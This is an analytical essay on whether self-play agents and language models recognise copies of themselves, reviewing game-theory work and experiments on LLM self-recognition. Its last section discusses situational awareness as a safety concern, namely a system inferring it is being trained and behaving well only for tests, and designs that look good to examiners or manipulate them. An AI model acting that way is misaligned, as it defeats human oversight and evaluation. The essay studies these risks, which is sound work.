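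Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma runs the same fixed policy, and a 20 percent chance that the opponent's choice is unrelated. Before it acts, it considers cooperation and defection equally likely for both players. If it kept its beliefs about itself and the world separate, it would expect the opponent to cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever it did. With joint beliefs about itself and the world, it expects the opponent to cooperate with probability 0.9 if it cooperates and 0.1 if it defects. Meulemans and colleagues have their agents plan with these conditional probabilities, following evidential decision theory, so this agent would cooperate under their payoffs.

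An agent could have joint beliefs and still give no weight to copies of itself. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses would lead it to give them some. In the idealized version of their theory, a universe gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. If two agents in a universe are alike, the program can be shorter because it can describe one and reuse the description for the other. They prove that, under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment on average.

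Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the agent's policy and 10 more to specify that the same policy also plays the other side. Describing one particular unrelated opponent of equal complexity instead takes another 1,000 bits. The universe with the copy is then 2⁹⁹⁰ times more probable than the universe with that stranger. But there are so many possible strangers that together they could still outweigh the copy by about 2¹⁰, or 1,000 to 1. Simplicity therefore makes the copy a serious hypothesis, but if each matching move multiplies the odds by 1.25, as assumed earlier, the agent would need about 31 of them to reach even odds.

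Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI, shows what happens when an agent has no joint beliefs about its policy and its environment. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, proposed by Marcus Hutter in 2000, that weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and plans perfectly on that basis. Self-AIXI also predicts its own future actions, but it keeps two separate sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues explain that its actions change only its beliefs about its own policy, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment. In self-play, it could learn to predict both players perfectly and never use one prediction to improve the other. It would have two models of the same policy and no way to connect them, as Ralph had two unconnected views of Ortcutt.

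Joint beliefs are most useful in situations that neither player has met before. Once an agent with joint beliefs has worked out its own response to a new situation, it can expect a similar agent to respond similarly, whereas an agent with separate beliefs about its opponent would need new observations. The recognition test with a new temporary rule creates this kind of situation, so an ideal agent with joint beliefs should pass it.

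In the theory, such an agent starts with a first-person perspective, because every universe describes the history from the position of one agent, whose actions are marked a. These universes are in effect centered worlds, so the agent never has to find out which player it is. It only has to find out whether the other player is similar, which is the part of recognition that evidence can settle.

Much of this may not apply to networks trained by gradient descent, which do not weigh hypotheses by program length, although reusing the same weights for two purposes is a kind of compression. The theory also suggests that the benefit may be small in ordinary self-play. A Bayesian predictor's total expected error over its lifetime is at most log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true universe. With a prior of one in a thousand, that is about ten bits. Joint beliefs lower this bound by giving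 more weight to universes with similar agents, but the reduction is the same however long the agent plays. After millions of games against its copy, a network has had ample data to learn each seat separately, so a preference for the shared explanation would matter most early in training or when something new happens.

### Hypotheses that contain one's equal

A Bayesian agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if the agent gave the true universe some positive probability at the start. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, after work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. Any positive probability is enough, but the condition is hard to satisfy when the true universe contains another agent that reasons in the same way.

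*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a regress. If each player predicts the other by simulating it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither simulation ever finishes. AlphaZero's designers avoided a finite version of this regress. If each of the 800 simulations in a search ran its own 800-simulation search to predict a reply, the whole search would take 640,000 evaluations, and a third level would bring that to 512 million. AlphaZero instead uses the network's quick guess for each reply, so it plans against a weaker player than its copy.

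AIXI has no such shortcut, because it is perfect by definition. Its hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that keep improving and never overshoot. These include every computable opponent. No program can approximate AIXI's own behavior this way, because finding the best plan over all these environments is harder than simulating any one of them. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and no theorem guarantees that the two would learn to predict each other, however many games they played.

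Adding the missing hypothesis does not help. If the first player adds the second player's policy to its list, its beliefs change, so its own best policy changes. The second player then has to add this new policy, which changes its best policy in turn, and so on. A solution needs a set of policies that already contains the best responses to every belief about that set.

Kalai and Lehrer give an example of a small set with this property, a family of "grim trigger" strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies its opponent is using, some strategy in the family is a best response.

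Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a set that contains every computable strategy. A player can ask the oracle whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, will produce a certain output with a probability above some number. Such questions usually lead to paradox, because a program could ask which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. In this example it flips a fair coin, so the program produces each output half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answer. With the oracle, players can include each other's actual strategies among those they consider possible. The same construction allows Self-AIXI to include its own policy among its hypotheses about itself. Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to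 agents with joint beliefs and add a second kind of oracle, which answers questions about the predictor's own forecasts.

No one could run either construction efficiently. A program can approximate some reflective oracles with increasing accuracy, but it can never compute how close it has come. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players consult the same oracle, though they consider it more sensible when one agent models itself and its surroundings. Two copies in self-play come closer to meeting the assumption than most pairs of players, because they share all their machinery.

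The problem arises only for reasoners that require exact predictions. A real network can use the hypothesis "it would do what I would do" without containing a full model of itself, by running its own policy once from its opponent's position. The prediction will be imperfect wherever the copy computes for longer than the prediction allows. In self-play, even a good predictor can consider that its opponent is like itself only if its design or training makes that hypothesis available.

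### Learning which message is one's own

Communication might provide a different route, since agents that talk to each other have reason to send information about themselves. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, tested whether agents develop self-referring signals when they start without any language, without a word for "I", and without any component that represents the agent itself. (They leave open whether such agents could be conscious.)

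In their game, each of the two agents has a private state with three possible values, which it sees only in the first of ten steps. At every step, each agent must choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. It can also send one of six symbols or stay silent. The agents are small recurrent networks with separate weights, and the main experiment trained ten pairs from scratch.

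All the pairs learned to communicate. Their messages were almost entirely about the sender's own state, and they raised the accuracy of the action that depends on the partner's state from 33 percent (chance) to 91 percent. Each pair invented its own code. When Wu and Xiao combined senders and receivers from different pairs, the receivers gained almost nothing from the first message on average, and over whole games the messages hurt performance in 51 of 90 combinations.

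Wu and Xiao call these messages indexical because the same rule for encoding a state produces messages about whoever sends them. This is weaker than the use of "I" in Perry's supermarket example, because no symbol stands for the sender. The receiver identifies the sender by the channel the message arrives on, and the task requires the messages to be about the sender's state. The result confirms that the agents solved the task, but does not show that they have any idea of themselves.

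In the more informative second part of the study, Wu and Xiao gave each agent an echo of its last message, which the program replaced with a random symbol a quarter of the time. Speaking carried a small penalty, so the agents often stayed silent. After a false echo, they became more likely to speak again, by about 12 percentage points on average, and the effect appeared in all ten pairs. A probe could always recover the intended message from the agent's memory, but it could recover the message actually sent only 75 percent of the time. The agent was evidently comparing the echo with what it had meant to send. The repeated message also helped the partner choose correctly.

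To check whether any feedback would have the same effect, Wu and Xiao trained ten more pairs whose "echo" came from the same agent's messages in a different game. The symbols were just as frequent but had no connection to what the agent had just sent, and these agents developed no reaction to changes in them.

In another condition, five pairs received both agents' messages in two unlabeled slots, and the program shuffled the order at every step. The agents still learned to tell which message was their own. When the experimenters altered an agent's own message, the probability that the agent spoke at the next step rose by 24 percentage points, compared with 7 when they altered its partner's message.

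This is the study's best evidence for something like self-reference, and it bears on Byrnes's argument. The input presented the two messages in the same way, and the agents still learned to treat one as their own. But they did not derive the first person from third-person information alone, because they also remembered what they had intended to send. Their first-person starting point came from acting, as it did for the game players.

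Distinguishing one's own message from a partner's is still different from recognizing that the partner is a copy. In one respect the two are opposed, because an agent that distinguishes the messages learns that the other one is *not* its own. To recognize its copy, an agent has to know both that the other player's move is not its own and that the same policy produces both moves.

Wu and Xiao could not have observed this second step, because their agents had separate weights, so an agent could speak one code and understand another. If one network played both sides, it would have to understand the code it speaks. It could interpret a message by working out when it would have sent the same one, much as Raileanu and colleagues' agents interpret moves. But it could do just as well by learning a separate translation table for incoming messages. An experimenter could test which method the network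 uses by adding a temporary instruction to both players' inputs that changes the code they speak, then checking whether the network immediately understands its copy's altered messages.

### Changing in step with the opponent

A person can test whether a figure in a mirror is his own reflection by waving to see whether it waves back, but this test does not work within a game of self-play. If one player tries an unusual move, its copy does not make the same move, because the two are separate players that share only a policy.

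Something similar to the mirror test happens over many games. Every update that changes how the agent plays also changes how its opponent plays. If the agent goes from attacking early in 30 percent of games to attacking early in 60 percent over some thousands of updates, so does its opponent. Anyone who logged both players' games would soon notice that the players always change together, which would be strong evidence that they are connected.

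The player keeps no such log. Its memory, if it has one, restarts with every game, so it sees an opponent with a fixed style and has no earlier style to compare it with. The weights last from game to game, but each update overwrites them to fit the current results, and the training objective doesn't depend on how the two players have changed. Meulemans and colleagues make the related point that value functions in ordinary reinforcement learning assume the agent's policy and environment stay the same, whereas their own agents also predict how both will improve.

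OpenAI Five was a partial exception, because its players fetched new weights during a game while keeping their memory of it. A player could in principle have detected that its own habits and its opponent's were changing together. But the changes within one game were slight, and neither player had a reason to track them.

A designer could provide this evidence by giving the network a record of how each seat played at earlier stages of training. Even then, two separate learners might change in similar ways because they were adapting to the same game. A copy would differ from a separate learner in that its sudden, arbitrary changes, such as a new favorite opening that is no better than the old one, would appear in both seats at the same update.

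## What language models recognise when they play or read themselves

A language model has the idea of a copy before it plays its first game, whereas a Go network would have to work it out from board positions alone. The language model gets the idea from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text. That text is full of people using the word "I", and includes stories about twins and clones and articles about programs that play against themselves. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues point out in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) that it also includes writing by language models and comparisons of that writing with people's.

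An experimenter can tell a language model that its opponent is a copy of itself, which is impossible with AlphaZero, whose only input is grids of numbers describing the game. But if a language model trained by self-play recognized its copies, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned to do so from its training text rather than from the games. To find out, an experimenter would have to test the same model before and after its self-play training.

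### One model in both seats

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is a good example of how researchers now train language models by self-play. A language model writes new two-player zero-sum games, in which the players place pieces on a grid, bet or bargain. After checks and variations, there are 336 versions. A smaller model, such as Qwen3-4B-Base, first imitates records of a larger one, Qwen3-32B, playing against itself, and then plays against a copy of itself. The training aims to improve the smaller model's general reasoning. Its average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning rose from 45.5 percent to 62.5 percent after imitation and 64.9 percent after self-play.

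For each move, the model receives the rules, what its player can currently see, and the format for its answer, then writes out some reasoning and its move. Li and colleagues list nothing else in the prompt, so the model is told that it has an opponent but not who or what it is. The training update treats the opponent's moves as fixed, as in ordinary self-play, so training gives the model no more reason to recognise its copy than it gave AlphaZero.

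The method builds on *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trained single models on tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a trading game. In *SPIRAL*, the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, sets which player the model is. Like OpenAI Five's player label, it identifies only the model's own seat. In games between copies, the first player won 43 percent at the start of training and 62 percent at the end, so players with the same weights can have quite different chances of winning depending on their seat.

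The two roles can also differ greatly. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have one model play both an attacker, which tries to provoke a harmful answer, and a defender, which tries to answer safely. The attacker receives a request and disguises it, and the defender receives the disguised version. Each role has its own instructions and writes reasoning that the other never sees. The defender therefore encounters its copy only as the source of a request, much as it would encounter a user.

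"Self-play" can involve models with different weights. *SPELL* (2025) has one model write questions, answer them and check the answers. It distinguishes such methods from those that train several models together. *SPADE* (2026) describes a method that trains more than one model, R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them, and training updates the two separately. Both copies come from the same model, but after the first update neither could truthfully say that the other runs its weights.

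### Telling copies that they are copies

If these prompts added that the opponent was a copy, would the model play differently? Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, studied this with ready-made language models and a public goods game, which economists use to measure cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. With two players, someone who contributes C points when the total is T earns

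(10 − C) + 1.6T/2

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so in a single round it does best by contributing nothing, whatever the other player does. Yet both players earn 16 points each if they contribute everything and only 10 each if they contribute nothing. This is the same conflict as in the prisoner's dilemma. With four players, a player gets back only 0.4 points for each point it contributes, but if it assumed that its choice determined all four players' choices, it would expect to get back 1.6.

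Long and Teplica told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or an opponent with the model's own name. They also varied whether the instructions asked the model to put the common good first, its own score first, or neither.

In the first two studies, prompts in the named condition falsely told each model that it was playing itself. GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 (235 billion parameters), with 100 games for each combination of instructions. These studies therefore measure how a model plays when it believes, or is at least told, that its opponent is itself. In the first study the effect was large. When GPT-4o had the cooperative instruction and Sonnet 4 the selfish one, Sonnet 4 contributed on average 3.9 points more per round if its prompt named the opponent as Sonnet 4. Except for Llama 4, models generally contributed more in the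 named condition if they had the selfish instruction and less if they had the cooperative one.

The second study reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name before every round, and stopped asking the models to explain their choices. No average difference exceeded 1.3 points, and several changed direction. In the situation where Sonnet 4 had contributed 3.9 points more in the named condition, it now contributed 0.3 points less. An effect that depends so much on phrasing and repetition is unlikely to come from a model's settled policy toward copies of itself.

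The third study matters most here because four copies of the same model actually played each other. All four copies had the same instruction, and each model played 50 games per instruction in both the named and unnamed conditions. Four models and three instructions gave 12 comparisons between the two conditions, and 7 were statistically significant.

Three of the four models played differently when their prompts said the other players were the same model, but not always in the same direction. With the cooperative instruction, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round in this named condition, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 points more. Qwen3 contributed more for the first five rounds, then settled at about 8 points in both conditions. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more in the named condition, while Llama 4 stopped cooperating earlier. GPT-4o showed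 no significant differences.

The same weights occupied all four seats in both conditions, so the difference came from the prompt. If playing together had been enough for the models to treat the others as copies, the name should have added little, so the prompt evidently gave them information they had not got from play. They had little chance to work it out for themselves, though, because they had seen no play in the first round and afterwards learned only the total contribution, from which they could calculate the average of the other three. With neither special instruction, Sonnet 4's contributions differed between the conditions only in the first half of the game. Perhaps it gradually learned from play what the named prompt had stated at the outset, but players in both conditions may instead have adapted to low contributions.

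It is less certain that the models were responding to the idea that the other players were copies of them. In the unnamed prompt, the model plays "against three other AIs", which are called "your opponents". In the named prompt, it plays "with" three others and the word "opponents" does not appear, which could by itself encourage cooperation. Long and Teplica also did not test a prompt that named a different model, so they can't rule out that Sonnet 4 would also contribute more if told it was playing with three GPT-4os. In that case, seeing its own name would not explain the increase.

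Every copy in the third study had the same instruction, but the prompt did not include this information. A copy with the selfish instruction therefore could not tell whether the others had it too, even if it fully understood that they were copies. A language model's behavior depends on its prompt as well as its weights, so a player that knows only that another has the same weights still has to guess the other's prompt.

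### Why a name is not yet "me"

In the first study, Long and Teplica asked the models for their reasoning. In one game, Sonnet 4 noticed that its prompt named the opponent as Claude Sonnet 4 and concluded that "this suggests I'm playing against another AI", which might think differently from a human player. That is not exactly a mistake, since a copy in another seat is another player. But Sonnet 4 used its own name only to classify the opponent as an AI, and did not reason that this AI would think as it did.

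Such remarks were rare, and the models seldom commented on playing themselves. Some mentioned that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities, which also describes a kind of player rather than a particular individual.

As with Perry in the supermarket, a name helps only someone who knows that it is his own. "Your opponent is Claude Sonnet 4" tells a model that it faces a copy of itself only if the model believes it is Claude Sonnet 4. Language models are sometimes wrong about which model they are. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models who they were. Nine named the right model family every time, but GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, called itself Claude in half of its answers. GPT-5, whose training text came from before its release, sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" could not be a real model because OpenAI had not released it yet.

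The public goods game could be used to test whether a model connects its own name with "me". The prompt would give a new rule, such as "you and every copy of you must contribute nothing in even-numbered rounds", and then name the other players, sometimes with the model's own name and sometimes with that of an equally capable model. If the model expects the rule to bind only the players with its own name, it must have connected that name with "you". This would combine the recognition test for game players with Kokotajlo's test of whether facts about a named model guide what a system does. The test would need several names for the other model, since a model might always expect the players it has read most about to follow instructions.

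### Opponents "like you"

A model can understand the phrase "AI models like you" without knowing its own name. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used the phrase in a guessing game with 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If you expect the others to guess at random, with an average of 50, you should guess about 33. If you expect them all to reason this way and guess 33, you should guess about 22, and so on down to the equilibrium of 0.

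Kim gave each model 50 prompts for each of three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". There were no actual opponents. Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans. For a typical model in this group, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. Replacing "other AI models" with "AI models like you" made a far smaller difference, with a median change of 0 and an average drop of 1.15 points.

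Kim treats the gap between humans and AIs as a sign of self-awareness, but a person who thinks that computers reason more strictly than people would show the same gap without believing they were a computer. The small additional drop in guesses for "like you" is better evidence, since the phrase refers to the reader. Of the 21 models, 20 guessed lower on average. The real difference may be larger, because 12 of the models already had a median guess of 0 against other AIs and could hardly go lower.

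Even so, a lower guess is a strange sign that a model has recognized a copy. If all the players are copies and make the same guess, they tie, whether the guess is 0 or 60. A player that was sure its opponents would guess whatever it guessed would have no reason to guess lower. The lower guesses make more sense if the models read "like you" as "as clever as you", which is about how well the opponents reason. Kim also cautions that the results may depend on the exact wording of the prompt.

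### Recognizing one's own writing

In these experiments, the models got their information about the opponent from the prompt. A model could also detect a copy of itself from what the copy writes, just as a game player could compare its opponent's moves with those it would have made itself. To do this, the model would have to recognise its own writing.

Bai and colleagues tested whether ten language models could recognise their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and every model then judged all of them. When asked whether it had written a text, a model that always answered "no" would have been right 90 percent of the time, because it had written only a tenth of the texts. The models averaged only 82 percent on the short texts and 72 percent on the long ones. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10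 and 11 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

The models attributed 94 percent of the short texts and 97.7 percent of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40 percent of the texts. Only five models named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four as the author of a long one. The reasoning that some models wrote out suggests that they regarded GPT and Claude as the best models and so attributed good writing to them. GPT-5 once attributed a text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely", but Gemini had written it, and Gemini used that phrase the most in this collection. Nearly all the models could name their own family, so recognizing one's own style is a separate ability from knowing one's name.

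Earlier studies had reported better results, and St. Amand and colleagues show that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety-related questions, and computer code. Models generally did better when they picked their own text from a pair than when they judged a single text. They also did better when the texts appeared inside a user's message than when each appeared as an earlier reply by the model. Accuracy also varied with the kind of text.

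Models also tend to identify the text they consider better as their own. St. Amand and colleagues measured each model's general quality by its Elo rating on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. In comparisons within a user's message, a model's accuracy at recognising its own text rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which its rating exceeded the other author's. When the other author was a much stronger model, accuracy fell below chance because models identified the stronger model's text as their own. When the researchers instead asked which text was better, the models' preferences for their own text closely followed their recognition scores.

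Quality does not fully explain the results, however. The researchers estimated how well each model would do against a rival with the same rating. In comparisons within a user's message, the estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 models (counting some twice, with and without written reasoning), and clearly so in statistical terms for 17 of them. When models judged single texts that appeared as their own earlier replies, the estimates were all within 5 percentage points of chance. Many models therefore seem able to recognize something about their own writing, but only in favorable conditions. However, equal ratings do not guarantee that two particular texts are equally good, and the study did not control for length or correctness.

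The ability to recognise its own writing comes closest to recognising a copy, because a copy in another seat writes with the same habits. But matching style, like matching moves, can be weak evidence of a copy, because language models learn from much the same text and often write alike. A model can also be wrong about which style is its own. When St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's writing as its own, it also did so when asked in ways it had not been trained on. It had learned to claim whichever style the training examples labelled as its own.

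### A mark for the model's own messages

Style matters less in an ordinary conversation, because the format already shows who is supposed to have written what. Standing instructions have the system role, the person's messages have the user role, and the model's messages have the assistant role. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied how 25 open-weight models use these roles. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions and presented each one in all three roles. The words were identical, so any difference in how a model processed them came from the role and its formatting.

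The researchers compared the models' internal activations for the three versions. At each layer they calculated

R = (distance from user to system version) ÷ (average distance from the assistant version to the other two)

A small R means the assistant version stands apart while the other two are close together. Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the user and system versions, and counted a layer if the assistant version had the smallest ratio for at least 80 percent of the texts set aside for testing. Thirteen of the 25 models had such a layer beyond the first third of the network. They call this difference a self-index, a mark for what belongs to the model's own role.

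They then asked each model who had written the message: the model, the user or the system. Seven models said "you", meaning the AI assistant, clearly more often for the assistant version. For Qwen3.8-27B the probability of this answer was 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others. All seven were among the 13 models with the mark. If the two properties were unrelated, this would happen with probability

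C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. Six models had the mark but did not use it to answer the question, and 12 had neither the mark nor the ability.

The researchers also changed the mark directly in six of the seven models. At each layer, they found the eight directions in the activations along which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most. When they gave an assistant message the values of its user version along these directions, the models almost stopped claiming it as their own. The reverse change made the models claim user messages more often, by amounts that varied widely between models. Random changes of the same size had little effect. After the targeted changes, the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two unrelated numbers. These results show that the models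 used the information, which a probe alone cannot show.

The researchers used a number-guessing game to test whether the mark mattered when nobody asked about authorship. One player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. The conversation includes a message whose writer claims to be the setter. The model should invite a guess if that message is in the assistant role, and make a guess if it is in the user role. Five of the seven setups that the researchers had edited (one model counted twice, with and without written reasoning) could play reliably enough to test. Changing the mark shifted the role these models took in the predicted direction, and never in the opposite one. The mark therefore guides what the models do, as first-person information should.

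But this recognition depends on the role that the conversation assigns to a message, not on who wrote it. The researchers wrote all the descriptions, so a model that "recognized its own message" had not written that message. In Qwen3.8-27B, much of the effect also depended on formatting. The program that prepares its conversations adds an empty space for reasoning to assistant messages. When the model answered without written reasoning, removing this space lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10.

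The role label also doesn't show whether the two speakers share weights. When two copies of a model converse, each receives its own messages in the assistant role and the other's in the user role. The label would help each copy keep track of which player it is, and would present the other as somebody else. Wu and Xiao's agents did something similar when they learned to tell their own messages from their partner's.

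A model can sometimes also check whether it intended the words that appear in its own role. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. The role was the same both times, so the model must have relied on traces of its earlier internal activity. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are very unreliable. Even a perfectly reliable check would work against recognizing a copy, because the copy's intentions leave no such traces in the model's own conversation and the model would treat the copy's words as someone else's.

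### Weights, conversation or character

These experiments test different things partly because "itself" has several possible meanings for a language model. It could mean the weights, which many conversations share. It could mean one conversation, including everything the model has read and written in it. Or it could mean the character the model plays, such as a helpful assistant called Claude, which developers shape through training after pretraining.

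The conversation corresponds to the player in a board game. In GameSmith, each seat has its own observations and reasoning, so if "me" means the conversation, "my opponent is me" is false. The mark that Li and colleagues found in messages and the traces of intention that Lindsey studied help a model keep track of itself as a conversation.

If "me" means the weights, "my opponent is me" is true in GameSmith and false in R-Zero. But weights alone do not determine a policy in the sense used for game players. The attacker and the defender in Liu, Jiang and colleagues' safety game have the same weights but opposite aims. To predict the attacker, the defender would have to work out what it would write itself if given the attacker's instructions. A name such as "Claude Sonnet 4" identifies the opponent's weights at best, not its instructions.

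A character is less tied to particular weights. Developers may keep the same name and manner across versions of a model, and a prompt can make the same weights play a different character. When GLM called itself Claude, it had in a sense taken on another developer's character. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports that models also differ in how they prefer to be described. GPT-5.2 preferred to be described as a mechanical process or tool, while Claude models generally preferred to be described as agents with coherent intentions. But a model's preference does not show which of these things guides its predictions when it plays, and the essay suggests that developers may have trained GPT models to play down their agency.

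The same essay argues that strategic interaction pushes language models to form a model of themselves, because predicting what people will do often requires predicting what they expect of the system. A chess player does this when they move quickly after a blunder to avoid drawing attention to the mistake. Playing poker or bargaining against a copy could have the same effect. But a system could learn how it looks to its opponent without knowing that the opponent is a copy, since it could learn the same thing by playing a stranger.

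An experiment could test whether a model applies "you" to its weights or to its usual character. The model would play a game with a new rule that binds "you and every copy of you". One opponent would have the same weights but a prompt that gives it another name and manner. A second would be a different model prompted to act as the player's usual character. The player would receive accurate information about both. If it predicted that only the first opponent would obey the rule, it would be applying "you" to the weights, and if it predicted that only the second would obey, it would be applying "you" to the character.

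## Whether either kind of knowledge reveals that the agent is a trained AI

Some AI safety proposals would confine a system to a narrow domain, such as games or mathematics, and withhold information about people, computers and its own training. A system that has no idea that people are testing it can't behave well just for the test. But if self-play could teach a system what it is, the plan might fail even though the system had never read anything about AI.

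An agent that recognizes its opponent as a copy of itself could infer that it is a trained AI. It might wonder how there came to be two of them and conclude that somebody made both.

### The case for keeping people out of the training data

The AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that the field should put more effort into AI systems that do not model humans. Their main reason is that people can check the work of such systems more reliably. In their example, an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people examine the design before it is built. A design that looks good probably is good if the AI knows nothing about what people find convincing. But if the AI has an accurate model of its examiners, the design may look good only because it suits their judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests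 instead of the subject.

A good model of people also makes it easier to manipulate them, and it makes the worst bugs more harmful. A programming error that reversed a system's goal would do less harm if the goal were about puzzles than if it were about what people want.

The main objection is that such a system might not be very useful. Most of what people want from AI is hard to specify exactly, and a system that models people can work out what they mean. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is not obvious how even a superb theorem prover would lead to a better future, because somebody would still have to turn human problems into tasks that make no reference to humans. They also doubt that any task is entirely free of information about people, since even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

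Their proposal concerns models of people, not a system's model of itself. But the two are connected, because a system with no concept of people cannot conclude that people are training it.

### General facts and self-locating facts

Knowing that it is a trained AI is part of a model's situational awareness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines this as a model's understanding that it is a model in a training process, what that process will reward, and what the world is basically like. He distinguishes general facts about the world, including how machine learning works, from self-locating facts about the model's own place in it, such as what sort of model it is, which laboratory is training it, and what year it is. Lewis's two gods knew all the general facts but lacked a self-locating one.

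Carlsmith expects capable models to learn a huge number of general facts. He is somewhat less sure that they will learn self-locating facts, but he thinks a model needs these when its work depends on its own circumstances. A robot butler must know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, and must know its own abilities to judge which tasks it can manage. A software assistant that runs somebody's calendar needs much the same kind of knowledge. It is less clear that coding requires it, and Carlsmith thinks developers should explore how far AI can do work like coding without it. Unless developers try to prevent this, he expects advanced systems to acquire a good deal of self-locating knowledge.

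By this standard, playing Go is more like coding than like being a butler. A player has to know which stones are its own, but it doesn't need to know anything about laboratories. If it recognized its opponent as itself, it would have one more self-locating fact, that its opponent runs the same policy. But this fact locates the player only in relation to its opponent, and the player could learn it without knowing where either of them is or what they are made of.

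### From "it plays as I do" to "people are training me"

An agent that reasoned from self-play to the truth about itself would need something like this chain of claims:

1. My opponent plays as I do.
2. It runs my policy.
3. Exact copies have a maker.
4. What the maker copied is a program.
5. Training shaped this program.
6. People run that training.

An agent can establish the first claim only by comparing its own habits with those of other players. Without that comparison, it may mistake a feature of the game for a feature of the players, especially in a symmetric game, where both sides face the same problem.

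Two players can play very similarly without sharing a policy. They may have learned from the same teacher, or each may have found the best way to play. They can even share mistakes. Several superhuman Go programs with different weights from KataGo's misjudged ring-shaped groups as it did.

An agent that overcomes these difficulties has recognized its copy, but to conclude that someone made the copies, it must also know something about how things come into existence. People know that skilled players don't normally come in exact copies, since even identical twins play differently. Bacteria, however, divide into nearly exact copies without anybody making them. An agent that has experienced only games might also treat the likeness of the players as one more rule, like the rule that White and Black start with the same pieces.

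To think of the copied thing as a program, an agent needs the concept of a procedure that can run in more than one place. Even then, it would have to consider that the copied thing might be something else, such as a living brain.

Not every program is trained, since programmers wrote the rules of many older chess programs by hand. An agent might suspect that it was trained if it played very well in common positions and badly in rare ones, a pattern that learning from practice tends to produce. But its weights usually stay the same throughout a game, so it doesn't observe itself learning.

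Finally, the agent would have to work out that people run the training. Another program could run it, and as far as the agent can tell, so could a natural process like evolution. If the agent had no concept of a person, it could not consider the possibility that people run it.

Uncertainty adds up over such a chain. If each of the six claims had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all six would be true with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. At 80 percent each, the probability would be about 26 percent.

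More games would not help with the later claims. Suppose an agent is certain that it faces an exact copy and wants to know whether both players are programs or both are organisms. A copy moves as the agent would, whatever the two of them are made of, so both hypotheses give each of the opponent's moves the same probability q. By Bayes' rule, after n moves,

odds of program to organism = prior odds × (q/q)ⁿ = prior odds

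Millions of games would leave the odds exactly where they were.

Meeting an exact copy of itself could change the agent's odds that it is a program, but only once. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 100 and believes that a program is 1,000 times as likely as an organism to meet its exact copy. The odds then become 10 to 1. The factor of 1,000 comes from what the agent knows about programs and organisms, which it could not have learned from the moves.

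Recognition is still useful because it lets the agent apply facts about its opponent to itself. Suppose the agent learns from some other source that its opponent is a program that a company is training. If it knows that the opponent runs the same policy as it does, it can conclude that the company is training its policy. An agent that knew only how the opponent plays would take this as a fact only about the opponent, just as Perry at first took the man in the mirror for another shopper.

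### A Go network, a reasoner and a language model

A Go network such as AlphaZero's probably doesn't get beyond the first claim, if it gets that far. It may have information about how its policy plays, but it has no concept of a program or a person. Someone who knows about people could tell from a Go board that people designed the game, but the network can't infer this without those concepts. Training also would not reinforce the idea that it is a program, because knowing this would not improve its moves or its forecasts.

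The difficult case is a strong general reasoner that has learned only from games and mathematics. None of the systems described so far is like this, so any account of what such a reasoner would discover is conjecture.

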